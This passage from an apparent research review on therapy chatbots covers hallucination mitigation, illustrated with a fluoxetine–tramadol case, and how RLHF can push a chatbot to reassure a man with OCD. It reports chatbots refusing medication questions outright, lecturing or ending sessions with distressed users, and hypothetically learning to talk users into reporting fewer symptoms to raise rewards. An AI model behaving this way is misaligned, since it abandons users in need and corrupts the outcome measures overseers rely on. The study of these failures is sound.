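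The website Live in the Future quotes hallucination rates for models released in 2026 from AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rates appear to show how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a right one. They can't be shares of all questions, because GPT-5.5 also answered 57% correctly. If the rates do exclude correct answers, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions, Gemini on about 21% and Claude on about 15%, although all three got about the same number right.

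These second-hand figures suggest that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess. They are weak evidence about therapy, where many questions are about facts that models have seen often, and where the user may describe a danger without asking a question.

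## Methods that reduce hallucination and the research still needed

Developers can keep many false statements out of a chatbot's replies without retraining the model. They can give it vetted documents to work from, have a second model check its claims, let it decline to answer when it is unsure, or replace its own words with clinician-approved text. In medical tests, some of these methods have produced large gains, but some have also made replies worse.

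One example shows where each method fails. A woman tells a chatbot that she stopped taking the antidepressant fluoxetine last week, that she has severe back pain, and that her husband has some tramadol, an opioid painkiller, left over from an operation. She asks whether she can take one tonight. She should not, unless a doctor or pharmacist who knows about the fluoxetine agrees. Both drugs can increase the effect of serotonin, and together they can cause seizures or serotonin syndrome, a reaction with agitation, tremor and a racing heart that can be fatal. Fluoxetine stays in the body for weeks after the last dose, so she is still at risk. A competent reply would explain this and ask why she stopped and how her mood has been since. A chatbot that answers without consulting a source might wrongly tell her that fluoxetine clears in two days and that one tablet is fine.

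### Retrieval from vetted guidelines

In retrieval-augmented generation, staff choose trustworthy documents, such as national guidelines, and a program splits them into short passages. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages closest to it in wording or meaning and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its reply from the question and the passages. Staff can update a document without retraining the model, and the reply can cite its source.

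Retrieval-augmented generation works well when the documents fit the questions. Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, tested a system that answers from a cancer centre's own articles on 26 herbs and supplements. Reviewers who did not know which model had written each answer rated 24 of the system's 26 answers correct, compared with 16 of 26 for the best of nine general-purpose models, all from 2024 or earlier. The system's answers were no more complete than those of the best general-purpose models. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* reports that DrugGPT, which draws on several drug databases, outperformed a wide range of other models on tasks including identifying drug interactions.

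Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a system that searches 300 guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The search put the right passage among the top ten for 99.1% of 7,901 queries. With retrieval, the source text supported 99.5% of what OpenAI's o4-mini wrote, up from about 35% without it. But a reply can be supported by a guideline and still be unsafe. The seven experts who reviewed the replies found an average of three unsafe ones each from o4-mini, and one each from GPT-4.1.

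Searches do much worse on messier questions. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined replies to 100 real patient questions and 100 exam-style cases. The search covered research abstracts, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. It returned 16 passages for each question, but only 22% of all the passages were relevant, and for a quarter of the patient questions none were. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's replies that contained no factual errors fell by six percentage points, from 68%.

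The experts also had a list of the essential points each reply should contain. The table shows the share of these points that the replies included.

| Passage containing the point | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B alone | Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
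| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped only when the model cited the right passage, and even then GPT-4o left out more than a quarter of the essential points. Results improved when a trained filter removed irrelevant passages and the system searched again using the model's first answer as the query. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on sets of exam questions. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 percentage points on the two hardest sets but did not improve on the other three.

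In the woman's case, the search might find the right passage, a warning against giving tramadol to people who take fluoxetine. The chatbot could reply that the warning applies to people taking fluoxetine, and that she can go ahead because she stopped last week. It would have quoted the guideline correctly but drawn a dangerous conclusion from it. To correct the mistake, it would need to know how long fluoxetine stays in the body, which may be in another document that a search for "tramadol" and "back pain" does not return. A second search using the first answer might find that document, because the answer mentions stopping fluoxetine. *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger for older people, for whom broadly accurate information can be unsafe if a model overlooks frailty or other medicines.

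Retrieval may also make a chatbot's mental health replies worse. In *When Retrieval Helps*, Oh, Kim and Choi (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, on counselling data and gave it access to 40 documents on coping, mental health education and safety. They then tested it with 120 questions that experts had written to provoke bad replies. The average failure rate was 2.5% without retrieval and 9.2% when the system retrieved passages for every question. The increase came mostly from therapy-related failures and unfounded assumptions about the user. The size of the effect is uncertain because these rates represent only about 3 and 11 bad replies, and LLM judges did most of the scoring.

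Oh and colleagues also tried retrieving documents only when a question raised a safety concern or the model's draft seemed to need support. This brought the failure rate back to 2.5%, so it avoided the harm but did no better on these questions than using no documents. The original model, before it was fine-tuned on counselling data, had not failed on any of the questions. Developers should therefore test a chatbot with and without each addition, including the fine-tuning.

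### A second model that checks claims

A checking system splits a draft reply into claims, looks for evidence on each, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The chatbot then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. *ClinicBot* (2026) combines retrieval from guidelines with automated checks that each answer can be traced to its sources. Checking only that a source exists is easier and already useful. In Kim and colleagues' study, the experts could not find 77% of the references that Llama supplied from memory and 13% of those that GPT-4o supplied.

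Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, report that detectors built for general text failed on clinical hallucinations in their earlier work, while LLM-based detectors trained on clinical examples with controlled errors also detected real errors. They also cite a study of clinical documents in which models trained to refuse readily often failed to spot factual errors, so a cautious model may not be a good fact-checker.

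If the chatbot tells the woman that fluoxetine clears in two days, a checker with a drug reference should catch the error. It is more likely to miss the misapplied guideline. The warning concerns people taking fluoxetine, and the woman stopped taking it last week, so a checker that examines each claim separately will find support for both. It also has to check whether the chatbot applied the guideline correctly to her situation. Like any check for false claims, it may still pass a reply that never asks about her mood.

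Adding more checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies about medication contain an error and a checker catches 80 of them. A second checker that also catches 80% would leave four errors if its misses were unrelated to the first one's, but 20 if both missed the same errors. Two models trained on similar web text may well both miss the false claim that a drug leaves the body as soon as a person stops taking it. Checkers also flag correct claims. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of the 900 correct replies, the chatbot will withhold or rewrite 45 of them.

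### Why the 1.47% rate does not apply to conversation

Checking for hallucinations is most reliable when a single text contains everything the model may say, such as the transcript of a consultation it is summarising. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, in 18 experiments that varied the prompt and workflow. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

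The notes contained hallucinations in 191 of their 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 84 (44%) could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. The notes also left out relevant content from 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences, though a smaller share of those omissions (17%) was serious.

The rate is an average over good and bad set-ups. A more detailed prompt reduced the number of serious hallucinations in 25 notes from four to one. Having GPT-4 list the facts before writing the note was meant to organise the information precisely, but it raised the number from four to 25 serious hallucinations. Some of the prompts came from the researchers' own product, and they tested only GPT-4.

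The 1.47% hallucination rate is a share of sentences, though people sometimes quote it as the overall rate at which medical chatbots hallucinate. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of being false, independently of the others, about one in five 15-sentence replies would contain a falsehood. The figure therefore cannot be compared directly with the 6.5% that Ni and colleagues measured, which is a share of whole replies.

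The lack of a source text matters more. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors counted a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. Under that rule, anything useful a chatbot told the woman about tramadol would be a hallucination, because her message contains no pharmacology. Evaluators of a conversation have to check claims against outside references, and there may be none for a claim about why she stopped her antidepressant. Retrieval supplies sources only for the medical facts. The woman is also less able to catch an error than a doctor reading a note about a consultation they attended, because she is asking about something she doesn't know.

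Even for summaries, a hallucination rate of 1.47% is at the low end. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for summarisation studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found rates of 23 to 25% when models summarised reports on the removal of blood clots after a stroke.

### Abstention and stated confidence

A chatbot needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong in order to abstain at the right moments. The model can state a confidence level, or a program can ask it the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. If confidence or agreement falls below a set threshold, the chatbot declines to answer or refers the user to a person. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of asking twice worked on factual questions, but they did not test it on anything like a conversation with a distressed person.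 The study of stroke reports suggests scoring each statement separately and flagging or suppressing the doubtful ones, which would suit a long reply better than withholding the whole reply.

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question will catch it guessing how long fluoxetine stays in the body, because its guesses will vary. But if the model has firmly learned that a drug stops having an effect when a person stops taking it, it will give a user the same wrong answer every time and appear confident.

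Even for a single question, the confidence threshold should differ between answers. She could die if the chatbot wrongly tells her to take the tablet, whereas wrongly telling her to wait until a pharmacist has checked would leave her in pain for a night. A developer could therefore require much more confidence for "yes" than for "wait". Telling her that the chatbot is 80% sure would not help her much, since she would still have to decide whether to accept a 20% chance that it is wrong.

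Suppose the chatbot replies only that it cannot discuss medication. The woman still has the pain and the tablets. She has also just admitted, perhaps for the first time, that she stopped taking her antidepressant, and she may feel turned away. She might then stop talking about it or ask a less careful chatbot. None of the studies above measured how often this happens.

A better reply would abstain from one claim and continue the conversation. The chatbot could say that it can't confirm the tramadol is safe for her, ask her not to take it before speaking to a pharmacist, and ask what led her to stop the fluoxetine. To reply this way, a model must identify the claim it can't support and still offer the help it can.

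### Approved wording for high-risk content

For doses, drug interactions and helplines, a developer can use prewritten text instead of letting the model generate it. A pharmacist or clinician writes a short text on each topic, and someone reviews it on a fixed date. When a classifier or a set of rules detects that a conversation has reached one of these topics, the program inserts the text word for word. Helpline numbers can come from a directory that staff keep current. They would have removed the eating disorder helpline from such a directory on the day the line closed.

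Ive and colleagues developed a related system, described by Lewis and colleagues, for a London hospital's guidelines. It used Llama 3.1 8B to find the relevant text but could display only exact extracts. In a test on only six small documents, it retrieved all the critical information and its output contained no invented information. An exact extract can still mislead someone if it applies to a different patient.

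For the woman, a pharmacist could have written that fluoxetine remains in the body for several weeks after the last dose, and that nobody should take tramadol in that time unless a doctor or pharmacist who knows about the fluoxetine agrees. This text deals with the false two-day claim and the misapplied guideline because it covers people who have recently stopped taking fluoxetine. But it protects her only if the program selects it. She may write "Prozac" and "Tom's painkillers", and a rule that looks for "fluoxetine" and "tramadol" will miss both.

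Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, illustrate this selection problem with a different kind of retrieval. The researchers, who work for the chatbot company Wysa, gave models clinician-labelled examples to help them classify new messages by risk. With the examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 86% of messages about panic attacks, up from 56%, but only 75% of harmless messages, down from 90%. Wysa's product uses this classifier alongside other safeguards and human review, and the study did not test the whole system. If a developer used such a classifier alone to trigger fixed text, a quarter of harmless messages would set off an unnecessary warning.

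Such a warning can disrupt the conversation. After twenty warm, informal messages, a paragraph that reads like a medicine leaflet may seem to come from someone else, and a user who has seen it three times will probably skip it the fourth time. The model could write a sentence before the fixed text to acknowledge her pain and a question after it about her mood. This makes the reply more natural but again lets the model weaken the warning, for example by adding that she probably needn't worry because she stopped last week. The program should therefore check the finished reply and block any sentence that weakens the approved text.

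### What research should do next

Suhas and colleagues point out that no hallucination benchmark specifically covers therapeutic dialogue. They propose seeding AI-generated therapy conversations with errors, such as invented diagnostic criteria, wrong steps in exposure therapy and false drug interactions, and testing whether a system detects them. Such a benchmark would be a good start, and researchers could build it within a year without involving patients.

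The set should also contain false credentials, invented memories of earlier sessions, unsupported claims about motives, and correct guidelines applied to the wrong person. Some errors should appear early and matter only ten messages later. Every conversation needs a matching version without the error, since a checker that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a balanced set of this kind, with 260 items, 131 of which reliably made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate. Items chosen because older models failed them may be too easy for current ones, so the set would need regular additions from real failures. Researchers need roughly 140 examples of each type of error to estimate a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points.

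Researchers can use the same conversations to measure omissions. Before seeing any reply, two clinicians would independently list what a competent chatbot must say or ask, and by which point in the conversation. For the woman, the list would include the warning about tramadol, the fact that fluoxetine stays in the body long after the last dose, and the question about her mood. Researchers should report false statements and omissions side by side for every method. They should also test current models, because the models named above in the tests of retrieval, summarising and risk classification, apart from Oh and colleagues' small Gemma 4 model, came out in 2025 or earlier.

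A different experiment is needed to test whether tentative wording helps people reject a chatbot's wrong interpretations. Researchers could invent a case in which a woman stops taking her tablets, and decide the real reason in advance. Volunteers would read the case with one of three versions of a chatbot's remark. The first would state that she stopped because she wants to punish herself, the second would add "perhaps" to the same claim, and the third would quote something she said and ask what she makes of it. Researchers would then measure how often volunteers reject an interpretation that doesn't fit the case. If "perhaps" makes no difference, developers should stop relying on it. The experiment should also include drug warnings, because a chatbot trained to sound tentative about motives might weaken those too, for example by saying that tramadol "may not be ideal".

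The least studied question is how users respond to an error or a warning. In a randomised study, researchers could give people a conversation containing one deliberate error and show some of them a source link, others a confidence level and others nothing. They would record who notices the error, who opens the link, and what each person says they would do next. If 30% notice the error without help and a link raises this to 45%, about 160 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The errors should be harmless, such as wrong opening hours, and the researchers should correct them before participants leave. Healthy volunteers tested in the afternoon will probably notice more errors than people who use a chatbot while in pain at night, so a later study should follow consenting users of a real service and record whether they call a pharmacist when the chatbot refers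 them to one.

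## Alignment: choosing what the chatbot should aim for

A chatbot free of bias and false statements can still do harm if it works towards the wrong goal. Alignment means making it work towards the right one. Someone has to decide what a therapy chatbot should aim for, and developers have to train a model to pursue that aim. A company can choose an excellent aim and still train a model that does not follow it, or train a model that reliably pursues an aim that is bad for its users.

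One hard case can help test every proposed aim for a chatbot. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) drove over a bump on his way to work and can't stop worrying that he hit a cyclist. A chatbot has told him four times today that he would have noticed a collision, and at nine in the evening he asks again.

In OCD, an unwanted thought causes distress, and the person does something to relieve it, called a compulsion. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains that the relief is temporary and that reassurance helps keep the disorder going in the long run. Seeking reassurance also passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it.

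In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 Reddit posts about AI from a forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, the poster described compulsions involving AI, such as asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make their decisions. Many knew this was a compulsion and wanted to stop. One person suspected that their friends thought they were getting better, when they had only moved their questions to ChatGPT. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not sample them randomly, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

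### Five possible aims

The simplest aim is to do what the user asks, which here means reassuring the man again. Adults are usually the best judges of what they want, and a chatbot that second-guesses them can be patronising and wrong. One of the posters said reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. But this man's request is part of his illness, so granting it may make the illness worse.

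A second aim is to do what the user would endorse later. A man with OCD who repeatedly asks for reassurance one evening might well wish, on a calm morning, that the chatbot had not answered. Sheppard Pratt, a US psychiatric hospital, suggests that people with OCD give their chatbot a standing instruction not to reassure them, much as a therapist might coach their relatives not to. Such an instruction would record the man's considered wishes, but he could cancel it when he is anxious or open a new conversation in which his fifth question looks like his first.

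Many users could not give such an instruction because they do not know that they have OCD. Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of US cases are undetected or undiagnosed. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, also object on privacy grounds to giving AI companies details of a person's mental health. They would rather have the chatbot infer excessive worry from how a person writes. The chatbot would then have to guess what that person would endorse, and it could be wrong.

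If the aim is to reduce symptoms, the answer depends on when someone measures them. If the chatbot reassures the man, he will probably feel better ten minutes later but may well be worse off after eight weeks. Even a good score at eight weeks could mislead, since he might be less afraid only because he has stopped driving. The measure would have to cover what he can do as well as how he feels.

A clinical protocol is clearer about what the chatbot should do. In exposure and response prevention, the standard form of exposure therapy for OCD, a person refrains from the compulsion, so the chatbot would not reassure him. However, a therapist first explains the treatment and agrees each step with the client. A man who hasn't agreed to any of this may only feel that the chatbot has turned him away. The fifth time he asks, he might also mention that he has found a fresh dent in the bumper. That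 is new evidence, and treating it as another symptom would be dangerous.

Professional ethics is the broadest candidate for what the chatbot should aim for. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues) describes the five general principles of the American Psychological Association's code, which include doing good without doing harm and respecting people's rights and dignity. These principles rule out pretending to be a psychologist or leaving a distressed man without help. They don't settle whether to reassure him, because avoiding harm favours withholding reassurance while respect for his choices favours giving it. The code relies on a trained practitioner to weigh these two principles against each other.

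None of the five is enough alone, but they can be combined. The chatbot could aim for the man's own considered goals, using the protocol as its method and staying within the limits of professional ethics. His later symptoms and activities would show whether it was helping.

A case report, *Co-occurring autism spectrum disorder (Level One) and obsessive-compulsive disorder*, suggests what the reply might look like. A therapist explains to a family that telling their child everything will be fine prompts more obsessive doubts, and that they should praise the child's effort instead. The chatbot could likewise tell the man that it can see how badly he wants certainty, that going over the evidence again is unlikely to help for long, and that it can stay with him while he gets on with his evening. It would still address the dent if he mentioned it, and a plain answer would have been reasonable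 the first time he asked.

It is uncertain where to draw the line between the first request and the fifth. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* notes that researchers lack good definitions of reassurance and support, and don't fully understand how appropriate reassurance differs from harmful reassurance. Guo and colleagues had two people independently label ten chatbot replies to health worries. The two agreed no better than chance on whether a reply encouraged "what if" thinking, and barely better than chance on whether it was balanced. Ten replies are too few to prove much, but a developer would need better agreement before using such labels for training.

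### How RLHF can strengthen the wrong habit

Suppose a developer decides that the chatbot should encourage the man without reassuring him. RLHF may still teach it to reassure, because the training depends on which replies raters prefer. In its usual form, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the conversation so far and y is the reply. The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score of π's replies. π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, a model can start producing odd text that scores well.

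The best possible model multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. For any two replies, this means

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

In this invented example, the chatbot has only two possible replies to the man's fifth question, one reassuring and one encouraging, and the starting model gives each half the time. Raters prefer the reassuring reply in 80% of comparisons. In a reward model, the gap between two replies' rewards is usually the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here those odds are 4 to 1, so the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the starting odds by exp(ln 4/0.5), which is 4², or 16. The even odds become 16 to 1, and the chatbot now reassures him about 94% of the time.

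The table shows why training settles there, with the reward for the encouraging reply set at zero.

| Share of reassuring replies | Average reward | Penalty for moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 94% | 1.30 | 0.23 | 1.07 |
| 100% | 1.39 | 0.35 | 1.04 |

Raters chose encouragement a fifth of the time, but the trained chatbot offers it in only about 6% of its replies because training amplified the raters' majority preference for reassurance. A larger β would weaken this effect, but even at β = 2 the chatbot would reassure him two thirds of the time, and the larger penalty would also limit useful changes.

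Clinical fine-tuning before RLHF might not be enough either. If fine-tuning had cut reassurance to 20%, the same RLHF step would raise it to 80%. But if the raters were clinicians who preferred encouragement in 80% of comparisons, reassurance would fall from 50% to about 6%. The choice of raters therefore largely determines what the chatbot aims for.

Real training is less tidy, because a model has countless possible replies and developers stop before reaching the exact optimum. Nobody has measured the 80% preference. Current chatbots also don't always reassure users. One of Barkhuff's posters said ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, though another said AI had encouraged their compulsions.

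### Why benefit that comes later is hard to reward

The obvious remedy is to reward the chatbot for how the man is doing weeks later. His immediate rating can't replace that measure, because the two may conflict. At nine in the evening, he would probably give the reassuring reply the highest rating. Collecting more ratings of this kind would only reinforce the reward model's error.

A later outcome is also hard to trace back to a particular reply. Over eight weeks he might exchange 600 messages with the chatbot, but researchers would have only one overall change in his symptom score to explain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scale runs from 0 to 40 and that people's changes have a standard deviation of 7 points. If a single reply shifts the final score by 0.05 points, researchers would need about 308,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If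 a consistent way of responding shifts the score by 2 points over the eight weeks, about 190 people per group would be enough, so outcomes can still show which general approach works.

Other things will have happened to him in those weeks, such as a change of medication or a less stressful job. Some users will stop using the chatbot before anyone can measure the outcome, and a company can't easily tell whether they recovered or gave up. A developer who waits three months for results may have replaced the model by then. And if the reward depends on what users report, the chatbot could learn to talk them into reporting fewer symptoms.

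Harm can build up even when each reply is useful. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-twenties with anxiety and depression who came to depend on ChatGPT to write emails, interpret social situations and make decisions. She grew increasingly uncomfortable doing these things herself. A single case cannot show that ChatGPT caused this, since worsening anxiety could also have increased her use. But she might have rated every email as helpful, and those ratings would not have measured her loss of confidence.

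### Attempts to write the aim down

In *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) proposed therapeutic alignment, which means aligning an AI system with values that support healing and wellbeing. They interviewed 21 people from around the world who had used chatbots for mental health support and compared their accounts with research on what makes therapy work. A woman overwhelmed by work said ChatGPT kept offering her productivity tips when she needed rest. A Nigerian man said it suggested seeing a therapist, although there are few where he lives and people there would usually advise him to pray.

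The interviews showed that users' control over the chatbot can conflict with their progress in therapy. People liked being able to change a prompt or start again when a reply did not suit them, and one said he could delete the conversation if he felt judged. But this freedom also lets people avoid what a good therapist would make them face. Song and colleagues suggest short, self-guided exercises that a person can complete in one session, which would preserve some control while giving the conversation a purpose. They did not build or test such a chatbot. As Barkhuff points out, none of the 21 people interviewed reported a diagnosis of OCD.

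In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model compares replies against it during training. The model's judgements replace many human ratings. Clinicians can dispute these written principles, which they can't do with the unstated preferences of hundreds of raters. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) argues that existing constitutions are too general for therapy. For example, they do not specify that a model should withhold reassurance that would reinforce avoidance.

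Williams and colleagues call for a clinical constitution that would allow for several schools of therapy and different cultures. They have not written one, though Moore and colleagues' list of 17 features of good care could be a starting point. A rule for the man with OCD would have to define what counts as a repeated request, make an exception for new evidence and describe what to offer instead of reassurance. Even then, training could go wrong, because the judging model might misapply the rule and the reward model copies its judgements. If the judging model still chose the reassuring reply 80% of the time, the chatbot in the invented example would again reassure him in 94% of its replies.

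Williams and colleagues also propose that regulators require developers to demonstrate alignment plausibility. A developer would have to show, with evidence from before and after release, that a product's stated values, training and post-release monitoring are together consistent with good outcomes. They model the idea on biological plausibility, the requirement that makers of a medical product explain how it could work. The proposal is so far only an argument, illustrated with a fictional product, TheraGPT, and they concede that methods for measuring alignment are far less mature than physiology.

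Medicine also shows the danger of trusting a plausible explanation. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. This seemed certain to save lives, but a large trial found that some of the drugs increased deaths. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence, but they leave the choice of measures mainly to developers. A developer could therefore choose user satisfaction and present the reassuring chatbot as a success. The proposal allows regulators to prevent this by setting minimum requirements.

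*Beyond Assistance* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2025) also takes a broad approach. It proposes guidelines for building mental health systems and a framework for evaluating trustworthiness, fairness, empathy and helpfulness. These criteria are sensible, but someone would still have to decide whether reassuring the man for the fifth time counts as helpful.

### Training on several aims at once

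Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. They surveyed 335 people who had recently had a mental health disorder, 62.7% of whom rated empathy as their top priority. The researchers turned 150 of the responses into patient profiles. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums. GPT-5 then played the patients in 100 of the profiles and ranked the replies on criteria such as empathy, safety and respect for the patient's autonomy.

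Their main method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reinforcement learning stage. MODPO adjusts each pair using reward models for the other goals. If the more empathetic reply is also the less safe one, training favours it less strongly.

The researchers compared models in head-to-head contests over 600 new posts. GPT-5 judged the contests in the role of the remaining 50 patients. The table shows the average share of contests each version won.

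| Training method | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint training on both | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merging separately trained models | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuning for empathy | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Adding safety to the training made the model somewhat less empathetic, but MODPO still did well on both. The percentages are relative to the other models, so the 62.6% does not mean 62.6% of the replies were safe. When the researchers trained for five therapeutic criteria as well as safety, the model won 52.3% of its safety contests, against 46.8% for the original Mistral model, and its advantage over the original was no longer statistically significant. They think the extra goals weakened the training signal for safety.

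GPT-5 supplied the preferences for training and also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce replies that GPT-5 rates highly. Clinicians in a blinded check also preferred the model trained on six goals to the original on every criterion, which reduces this worry. But they agreed with one another only slightly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. The study looked at immediate replies from one small model and did not measure whether anyone's symptoms improved.

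Beikzadeh and colleagues say that safety must remain a hard constraint, but their method gives each goal a weight and lets a gain on one offset a loss on another. In the man's case, the combined reward might be

r = w × r(comfort) + (1 − w) × r(recovery)

Suppose the reassuring reply scores 1.39 higher than the other reply on comfort and 1.39 lower on recovery, again with invented numbers. With equal weights and β = 0.5, the gaps cancel and the chatbot still reassures him half the time. Giving comfort three quarters of the weight raises this to 80%, and giving recovery three quarters lowers it to 20%. Training on several goals makes the trade-off visible, but someone has to choose the weights, w.

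### Checking behaviour against professional ethics

Iftikhar and colleagues examined how chatbots break the rules that bind therapists. Over 18 months, seven peer counsellors wrote prompts telling chatbots to use CBT and tested them in 110 sessions, with themselves as the clients. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a chatbot responded to what real clients had said in published conversations. The researchers used this material to identify 15 kinds of ethical violation.

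Some violations arose from following the method too closely. One chatbot kept labelling different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. Others lectured clients or ended the conversation when a distressed person needed help. Putting a protocol in the prompt is therefore not enough to ensure ethical behaviour. The study does not show how often each violation occurs, and the models it used (GPT-3 to GPT-4, and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3) are now old.

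Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *PsychEthicsBench*, from 392 principles in Australian codes and policies for psychologists and psychiatrists. Its 1,377 multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows the principles, and its 2,612 open questions test how the model behaves. GPT-5-mini judged the replies to the open questions. A reply counted as ethical if it passed a basic quality check and broke none of eight kinds of rule, including those on confidentiality, false credentials and professional competence.

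The researchers tested 14 models, including five trained for mental health. Four of these gave a smaller share of ethical replies than the general models they were built from:

| General model | Ethical replies | Mental health version | Ethical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | Crispers-7B | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.8% | Crispers-14B | 64.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | SQPsychLLM-8B | 9.7% |
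| Llama 2 13B | 48.9% | MentaLLaMA-13B | 60.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.9% | EmoLLaMA-13B | 44.5% |

More than half of SQPsychLLM's replies failed the quality check, so its very low score is partly due to badly written text. MentaLLaMA gave more ethical replies than Llama 2 but did much worse on the multiple-choice questions, which suggests that knowing the rules and following them are separate skills. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial chatbots.

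The case of the man with OCD would also fit this benchmark poorly. Shen and colleagues based each question they generated on a single principle, but his case is hard because two principles conflict. The benchmark would be more useful if it included such conflicts, with several clinicians' judgements and reasons for each. Its finding that refusing to answer is a poor sign of ethical behaviour also applies to his case, since a chatbot could withhold reassurance in a way that leaves him alone with his fear.

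### Who should choose the aim

Developers now largely choose what a chatbot should aim for. Song and colleagues note that companies write the instructions for their raters and that RLHF usually treats disagreement between raters as noise, so the majority's preference prevails. There are good practical reasons to leave the choice with developers, who can see patterns across millions of conversations, correct a fault within days and take responsibility for the whole product. However, Guo and colleagues argue that developers may choose caution to limit their own liability, and Williams and colleagues worry that developers profit when people keep talking.

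Clinicians are better placed than ordinary raters to judge the man's case because they are trained to recognise when immediate relief does harm, and they answer to professional bodies for their decisions. But they disagree with one another, and they may reject things that users value. The psychologists in Iftikhar and colleagues' study objected to a chatbot saying "I understand" because it has no self that could understand. Many of Song and colleagues' interviewees valued the empathy they sensed from a chatbot, and one feared that a therapist might report him to the police.

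Users have to live with the results, and only they know how much their faith or family should count. The case for letting them decide is strongest when they can choose calmly and in advance, as with the standing instruction. Developers could protect that choice with a delay, so that if the man cancelled the instruction at nine in the evening, the change would take effect the next morning. This would not help people who don't know they have OCD. The posters in Barkhuff's study also disagreed about whether AI reassurance helped them.

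If one company's chatbot stops giving reassurance, users may move to a competitor's. No company can solve this problem alone, but regulators can, because a rule that binds every company would protect the more careful ones. According to Williams and colleagues, Australia's medical regulator has said that general-purpose AI used for a medical purpose may count as a medical device. Developers would then have to prevent such use or show that it is safe. But regulators are slow, and their rules apply only within their own jurisdictions. Shen and colleagues note that many US states allow involuntary treatment mainly because of imminent danger, whereas Australian law also considers whether treatment is necessary and whether the person can make decisions.

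Several groups could share the choice. Regulators could set minimum standards and require evidence of outcomes, and clinicians and people who have had mental health problems could write the detailed principles. Users could choose among approaches that meet those standards. Developers would still do the training, but they should publish the principles and weights they used so that others could challenge them.

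### Research on rewards tied to later outcomes

Researchers first need to find an early signal that predicts recovery. They could recruit 200 people with OCD whose clinicians agree to supervise them. Whenever a participant repeated a request for reassurance, the chatbot would choose at random between two replies that the clinicians considered acceptable. One might offer only encouragement, and the other might give one sentence of information first. If each participant made three such requests a day, two weeks would provide 8,400 observations.

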